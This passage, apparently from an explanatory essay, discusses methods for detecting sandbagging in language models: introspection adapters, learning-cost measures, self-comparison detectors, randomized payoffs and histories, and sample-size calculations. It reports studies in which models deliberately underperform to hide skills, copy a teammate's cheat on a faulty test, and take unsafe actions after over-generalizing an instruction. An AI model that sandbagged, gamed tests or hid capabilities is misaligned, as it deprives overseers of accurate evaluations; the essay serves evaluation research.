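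A later method uses introspection adapters, small sets of added weights that researchers train to make a model report behaviours it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), an adapter led the sandbagging models from the auditing game to report sandbagging more often than any of the non-sandbagging models in the comparison. The sandbagging models did not describe what they specifically did, so their reports are useful as a warning but don't yet identify the behaviour behind it.

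### When training reveals a skill and when it teaches one

If a model scores higher after training, it may have had the skill all along or learned it from the training. Gneezy and colleagues avoided this problem by announcing their payments too late for students to study. Training always changes the weights, so a tester can't rule out learning in the same way and has to consider how much the examples could have taught the model.

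If a model improves sharply on a hundred chemistry questions after seeing one worked answer to a different question, it probably already had most of the knowledge, because that one answer doesn't contain the others. Improvement after thousands of examples is weaker evidence, because the examples might have taught the model the subject.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to measure how much a model learns. They start from its surprise at each correct answer, in bits. If the model gives the correct answer a probability p, its surprise is −log₂(p), which is 2 bits for a probability of 25% and 0.15 bits for 90%. They record the surprise at each training example just before the model learns from it, then compare the total with the finished model's average surprise at new examples:

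excess description length = total surprise at n training examples − n × final average surprise

Two models could both start at 25% and finish at 90% after 100 examples. The first might jump to 90% after one example, while the second model's surprise falls steadily throughout.

| | Surprise at the start | Surprise at the end | Excess description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2 bits | 0.15 bits | About 1.8 bits |
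| Second model | 2 bits | 0.15 bits | About 92 bits |

The two models score the same as each other both before and after training, but the second had to absorb about 50 times as much information from the examples. It was probably learning the skill, while the first probably already had the skill and needed only a little information to start using it.

A small number of bits doesn't prove this, however. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model can learn a lot about a simple rule from one example, and that models often improve quickly at first because they are learning the answer format. In the auditing game, for example, one task was noughts and crosses against a program that always plays the same way. After a single demonstration, most of the models, including honest ones, won almost every game because they could copy the winning moves. A tester could detect this copying by changing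 how the opponent plays.

The size of the improvement can also mislead. Oak gained about 35 points on hacking tasks from one demonstration, but only 13 from its password. If the password unlocked everything Oak was withholding, the other 22 or so points came from something else. For example, the demonstration may have shown Oak a better way to use its tools. That would count as better elicitation if Oak could already have worked that way, and as new learning if it couldn't.

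The type of training also doesn't show whether a model already had a skill or learned it during training. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes that good demonstrations can pass on behaviour that a model wouldn't have produced by itself, while training with rewards may only make its existing behaviour more likely. A tester who wants to avoid teaching the skill might therefore prefer rewards, but they work only if someone can judge the answers reliably, and they can't reinforce good answers that the model never gives.

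Nobody may be able to write good enough demonstrations for open-ended research. Training a reasoning model to copy another model's solutions could also disrupt the way it normally works through a problem, which would lower its score for reasons unrelated to sandbagging.

### A detector that recognised the model instead of the lie

A detector that could identify deceptive answers from their text alone would save the time that training, noise and repeated tests take. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested detectors that convert an answer's text into numbers and look for patterns that distinguish deceptive answers from honest ones. The detectors caught 89% of the deceptive answers in a test that mixed answers from different models, but only 2% (confidence interval 0% to 8%) when the honest and deceptive answers came from the same model.

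The detectors had learned to recognise which model wrote an answer, and they were also good at telling two honest models apart. The insurers' claims tables had a similar flaw, because drivers with full cover could differ from other drivers in more than their cover.

Lin and colleagues found a related problem when a trusted model rated how suspicious the answers were. It tended to rate wrong answers as more suspicious than right ones (a correlation of −0.66 between correctness and suspicion). A weak but honest model would look like a sandbagger, as Yew did to the people auditing it.

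Comparing a model with itself removes these differences, just as Lazear's separate baseline for each installer removed lasting differences between workers. *Same Question, Different Lies* describes one such comparison, in which a model gets the same question in several wordings. A model that doesn't know the answer should make much the same errors each time, while one that is deliberately underperforming may vary how it does so. The check would miss a sandbagging model that always gives the same wrong answer.

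With this approach, Lin and colleagues caught 67% of sandbagging cases while wrongly flagging 5% of honest ones. That detection rate is much better than 2%, but honest cases may greatly outnumber sandbagging ones. If 5% of the cases a tester examined were sandbagging, only about 41% of her alarms would be correct, so she would need other evidence before accusing a particular model.

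## An evaluation that varies stakes across episodes

Comparing a model with itself removes differences between models, but the tester still has to decide what to change between runs. She could raise the payoff for a good result or give the model more help. The illustrative evaluation below does both, using scores from a formula rather than from real models.

### Two changes on the same tasks

The tester runs many copies of one model on the same tasks. For each run, one random draw determines whether a good result earns the model an extra payoff. A second draw determines whether it gets help, such as a manual for the software it has to use. The offer of a payoff contains no advice about the task, and copies without the offer get a neutral note of the same length in the same place.

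The production curve q = M(1 − e^(−kx)) gives the expected scores, where M is the model's ceiling and kx rises with its effort. Three models all score about 0.60 at the start:

- Model A has a ceiling of 0.60 and is trying fully.
- Model B has a ceiling of 0.90 and a kx of 1.10, so it scores 0.90 × (1 − e^(−1.10)) ≈ 0.60. The payoff makes it raise kx to 2, which gives 0.90 × (1 − e^(−2)) ≈ 0.78.
- Model C is the same as B, but doesn't care about the payoff, so its kx stays at 1.10.

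Suppose the manual supplies missing knowledge and closes half the gap between a model's ceiling and a perfect score. A's ceiling then rises to 0.80, and B's and C's rise to 0.95.

| | Neither | Payoff only | Help only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Model C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

B's rise under the payoff shows that it wasn't making full effort at the start and that its ceiling is at least 0.78. The payoff alone can't separate A from C. Nor can help, unless the tester knows what kind it is. If help supplies knowledge, A gains 20 points and C only 3. If it halves the work, it doubles kx, so A gains nothing and C rises to 0.90 × (1 − e^(−2.2)) ≈ 0.80. A jump from 0.60 to 0.80 could therefore come from a weak model that learned something or from an unmotivated one that had less to do. A real manual probably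 does some of each, so the tester needs another way to tell A from C.

Help is still useful for checking whether scores can move at all. If neither change affects the scores, the tasks may be faulty, or the model may be aiming for a particular score. The tester could then put complete solutions in the prompt. A model that still scores 60% probably doesn't lack ability, though it may be refusing or ignoring the text.

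A model that misjudges its own ability will have difficulty hitting a target score. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that every model they tested overestimated how many coding tasks it could solve. Suppose a model can solve 60 tasks out of 100 but predicts that it can solve 80. If it aims for a score of 50 by trying its best on 50 of those 80, it will get only about 38 right.

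Su's experiment used a similar crossed design, varying both the incentive wording and the resources for each task. With ordinary resources, the success rate was 90% under neutral wording and 87% when the prompt said the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on success. With extra resources, it was 100% under both, so the incentive wording could not raise it further. Most of the tasks were too easy even with ordinary resources, so almost all the information came from 15 scheduling tasks.

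A tester can avoid this problem by choosing tasks of medium difficulty. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) aimed for success rates between 25% and 75% and checked them on a separate set of tasks.

### Checking that the payoff matters to the model

The tester needs a positive control to tell A from C, meaning a task on which she already knows the model responds to the same payoff. It might be a long, harmless proofreading job that the model usually abandons early but finishes when it expects the payoff. If she can find such a task for A, she can rule out indifference to the payoff as the reason its main score stayed flat. She would find no such task for C, so she could infer nothing about its effort from its flat score.

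The control should involve real work. In Malenfant's game, some models followed the points closely, but the action that earned more points took no more effort than the other. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) has the same limitation. It studies matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if both make the same choice and the other wins if they don't. When the payoffs favoured one option and Gemma 4 could reason first, it picked that option in all 40 replies for 65 of the 72 prompt versions. When models had to answer immediately, two of the three showed no clear response to their own prize. The tester should therefore use the same reasoning setting for the control and the main tasks.

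Even a good control can't rule out that a model has a motive to earn the payoff but a stronger one to hide a dangerous skill. The tester could check how well her payoff works against such a motive by trying it on a model she knows is holding back, such as the Kimi model that Haroen and colleagues trained to believe in the penalty for high scores. If the payoff doesn't bring that model's score back up, a flat score from an unfamiliar model is weak evidence of full effort.

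### How many runs it takes

Suppose the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 65%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of independent runs she needs in each condition is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

or about 1,500. B's 18-point rise would need only about 100. By the same calculation, the 160 answers per model and prompt that Belotti and colleagues collected could reliably reveal a gain of about 14 points at best.

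The tester can save some runs by testing all four combinations of payoff and help. If the payoff has the same effect with and without help, she can pool the two comparisons and needs only about 750 runs per combination. But to detect a 5-point change in the payoff's effect when help is added, she needs nearly 3,000 per combination.

These figures assume independent runs, while testers often run the same tasks many times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, which also works for one model under two payoffs:

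number of tasks = 7.84 × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / δ²

K is the number of runs per task in each condition, and δ is the smallest average effect worth detecting. ω² is how much the payoff's true effect varies between tasks, and σ₁² and σ₂² are how much results vary between runs of the same task under each payoff. More runs per task shrink the terms containing σ₁² and σ₂² but leave ω² unchanged.

Suppose the effect has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, and σ₁² and σ₂² are both 0.15. With 500 tasks and three runs of each per condition, the smallest average effect the tester could detect is about 5 points. With 50 tasks and 30 runs of each, she would still have 1,500 runs per condition, but the smallest effect she could detect would be about 9 points.

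In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), running each task 13 times multiplied the variance by 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and outcome. At those rates, an evaluation that needs 1,500 independent runs would need 3,600 to 18,600 runs instead. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that can account for repeated runs when it calculates standard errors.

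Variation between tasks matters only if the tester wants to generalise to other tasks. If she only wants to show that a model held back on these 50 tasks, she can treat them as fixed and leave out ω², which lowers the smallest effect she can detect to about 4 points.

### Giving each copy a different past

Unlike an insurer, a tester can assign past records at random. She might show half the copies of an agent a record in which high scores brought the promised reward, and show the other half the same answers and scores without the reward. The copies have the same weights, so lasting differences between agents can't explain a later difference in scores between the two groups.

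However, a history can affect a language model's behaviour without changing its incentives, because language models tend to continue the patterns in front of them. Su proves that new conditions can alter an agent's best choice only by changing what it can do, what it gains or what it believes. That proof covers agents that always choose what is best for them, so it doesn't account for this tendency.

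A model may learn something about its task or its own ability from earlier episodes. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine coding contracts, each worth $1 for success and −$1 for failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts after seeing how earlier ones had turned out, while GPT-4.1's choices hardly changed. The payoffs never varied, so Sonnet was responding to what it had learned or becoming more cautious after its losses.

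Pakhomov and colleagues found that the same record can help or hurt depending on whether it is true. They froze an agent just after it had changed a database and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They separately varied whether the record said the change had succeeded or failed and whether the database contained the change. The table shows how often the models completed the whole task.

| Record says the change | Change missing from database | Change present |
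|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 28% | 49% |
| Failed | 45% | 38% |

The two messages also differed in detail, which may explain some of the gaps. But nobody offered the models a reward, so a tester who saw only one column could easily mistake an effect of information for an effect of incentives. If she invents a record, the files and databases have to match it.

A model may imitate what it sees in the record. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, some models partly copied their own mistakes. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that when seven open-weight models gave wrong answers to difficult science questions, more than three quarters of those answers repeated a mistake already in the conversation. A history of poor results could therefore lower a model's score without changing how much it wants to succeed.

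Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows how to separate imitation from the effect of a consequence. Agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, and they saw a teammate's cheat in a shared record. When the cheat was marked as accepted by the system, 96% of agents copied it. When the record had an extra line stating that an audit had reversed the decision, 68% did. The cheat was identical, so the 28-point drop came from the stated consequence. The 68% rate is far above the 7% of agents that cheated when working alone, probably because the record had given them a method or an example to follow. The drop may not reflect a wish for approval, since the agents could have read acceptance as permission.

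In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users tell agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores. The agents then faced simulated high-stakes tasks in a new session. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in less than 1% of cases when it had no memory of the chores, but in 66% to 81% when it had its own notes about them. It had applied an instruction about a small job as a general rule. Similarly, a model with a history of being rewarded for short answers might learn to be brief, and its score on a hard task would then fall even if it was pursuing the reward.

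The form of the history also matters. Raw transcripts usually had a weaker effect than notes in these experiments, but a stronger one in Vaid's. Within the same conversation, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time after seeing a cheat accepted, compared with 32% when their first record had been empty. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

A model may notice that someone has made up its past. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into models' earlier replies, then asked the models whether they had written those replies. When the text contradicted its usual preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 noticed in 9% to 35% of cases, with no false alarms. Models rarely mentioned the inserted text unprompted, but some silently reverted to their usual answer.

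Some models, notably GPT-5.2 and Gemini, were more likely to claim a coding transcript as their own if the work had succeeded. They might therefore be less likely to accept an invented history of failure than one of success, which could bias a comparison between good and bad records.

The tester can reduce this problem by using genuine transcripts. She runs the model many times on the same earlier tasks, saves the transcripts and assigns them at random to fresh copies of the model. To study incentives, she keeps the transcript the same and varies only the consequence that follows it.

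She can also test every combination of history and current payoff. Suppose model B learns from the record whether the tester keeps her promises, and scores as follows (the numbers are again invented).

| Record | No extra payoff now | Extra payoff now |
|---|---|---|
| Tester kept her promises | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Tester broke her promises | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The payoff adds 18 points after kept promises and 3 after broken ones. Imitation or a lesson about the task would normally shift both columns, so the 15-point difference suggests the model is responding to how believable the offer is. About 300 independent runs in each condition would be enough to detect this difference. Suspicion could still explain the pattern if broken promises look more like part of a test.

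### Memory, tenure and a reason to care about the future

In the design so far, the agent receives its reward at the end of the current episode. An agent that keeps its memory and expects to go on working could also try hard to protect its later rewards, as the South African borrowers did when the lender promised them cheap future loans. Su models this for personal AI agents, which may keep the same account and memory for months.

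In the model, the agent earns a bonus for each success that the employer can verify. After a verified failure, the employer stops paying bonuses for good. The agent's concern for the future is δ, the weight it gives to the next period's payoff relative to the present one. An agent with no stake in the future has a δ of 0. By Su's formula, high effort is worthwhile if

δ ≥ (u_L − u_H) / u_L

where u_H and u_L are its expected payoffs per period from high and low effort, after subtracting the cost of the effort.

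Suppose the bonus is 10 and the employer can verify every result. High effort costs 4 and succeeds 80% of the time, while low effort is free and succeeds 50% of the time. Then u_H is 8 − 4 = 4, u_L is 5, and the threshold is (5 − 4) / 5 = 0.2.

This formula overstates how strongly future bonuses encourage hard work. The proof assumes that slacking always ends the bonuses and hard work always preserves them, but the employer sees only successes and failures. A hard worker still fails 20% of the time, and a slacker succeeds half the time. With these probabilities included, always working hard is worth 4 / (1 − 0.8δ) and always slacking is worth 5 / (1 − 0.5δ), so hard work is the better choice only when δ is above 0.5.

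Su also ran simulations of 3,000 tasks each, with 20 random seeds. Removing tenure from the full system lowered the value produced per unit of cost only from 16.67 to 16.66. Su attributes this to the immediate bonuses, which were already large enough to make effort worthwhile. In a further simulation, tenure raised effort slightly more when verification was strong than when it was weak, although in theory tenure should matter most when verification is weak. Su doesn't count this as support for the theory and says that a proper test would need weaker verification and smaller bonuses.

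The simulation doesn't show how real agents respond, because Su programmed the simulated agents' responses. For example, under a fixed prompt their effort fell by half in about 42 tasks because Su had set a decay constant of 60 tasks, which implies a half-life of 60 × ln 2 ≈ 42 tasks.

Su's experiment with real models used short, separate tasks with no memory or tenure, so it doesn't test this part of the theory.

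A tester could study tenure directly by telling some copies that they will keep their record for ten more episodes and others that this is their last. If future rewards motivate the model, the copies told this is their last episode should try less hard. She should then run the ten episodes, so that later copies can see from genuine records that such statements are true.

### Changing the stakes after the model has chosen

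The surprise interest rates in South Africa separated borrowers' choice of a loan from their behaviour afterwards. A tester can do something similar by letting a model choose a task under one set of stakes, then changing the stakes before the model starts work.

The contracts that Barkan and colleagues used are a good starting point. Models accepted or declined them in a broadly rational way given their own estimates of success, though those estimates were too optimistic. A model's choice is therefore some evidence of what it thinks it can do.

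Suppose a contract awards 1 point for success and deducts 4 for failure, so it is worth accepting only if the chance of success exceeds 80%. Of the copies of the agent that accept, a random half keep these terms. The other half learn, before starting, that success will lead the developer to restrict the skill. If 85% of the first group succeed and 55% of the second do, the 30-percentage-point gap can't come from differences in which copies accepted, because both groups accepted the same contract.

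This is the same accuracy gap as in the tests that penalize high scores, but the model's choice to accept the task adds a forecast of success, made before it had a reason to look weak. That forecast is weak evidence, because an overconfident model may accept tasks it can't do. The copies whose terms stayed the same succeeded 85% of the time, which is much better evidence of ability.

The tester could also compare copies that chose differently but ended up with the same stakes. Among borrowers, that comparison measured selection. But identical copies have no lasting differences, so if they choose differently on the same prompt, the cause is randomness in text generation. One copy may happen to generate a promising idea before it decides, accept the contract and then do well. The difference in performance between copies that accept and copies that decline would measure how much such early ideas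 matter, not hidden types. The comparison is impossible if every copy makes the same choice.

Selection matters again when the tester offers the contracts to different models, or to differently trained versions of one model. A version that hides its ability might decline hard tasks that an otherwise identical honest version accepts, so its refusals would be poor evidence of what it can do.

The change in stakes also has to come before the model does the work. Barkan and colleagues switched reasoning off for these contracts, because a reasoning model could have solved the whole coding task before deciding whether to accept it. To test a reasoning model, the tester would need longer tasks that require tools, and would have to withhold the tools until she announced the new stakes.
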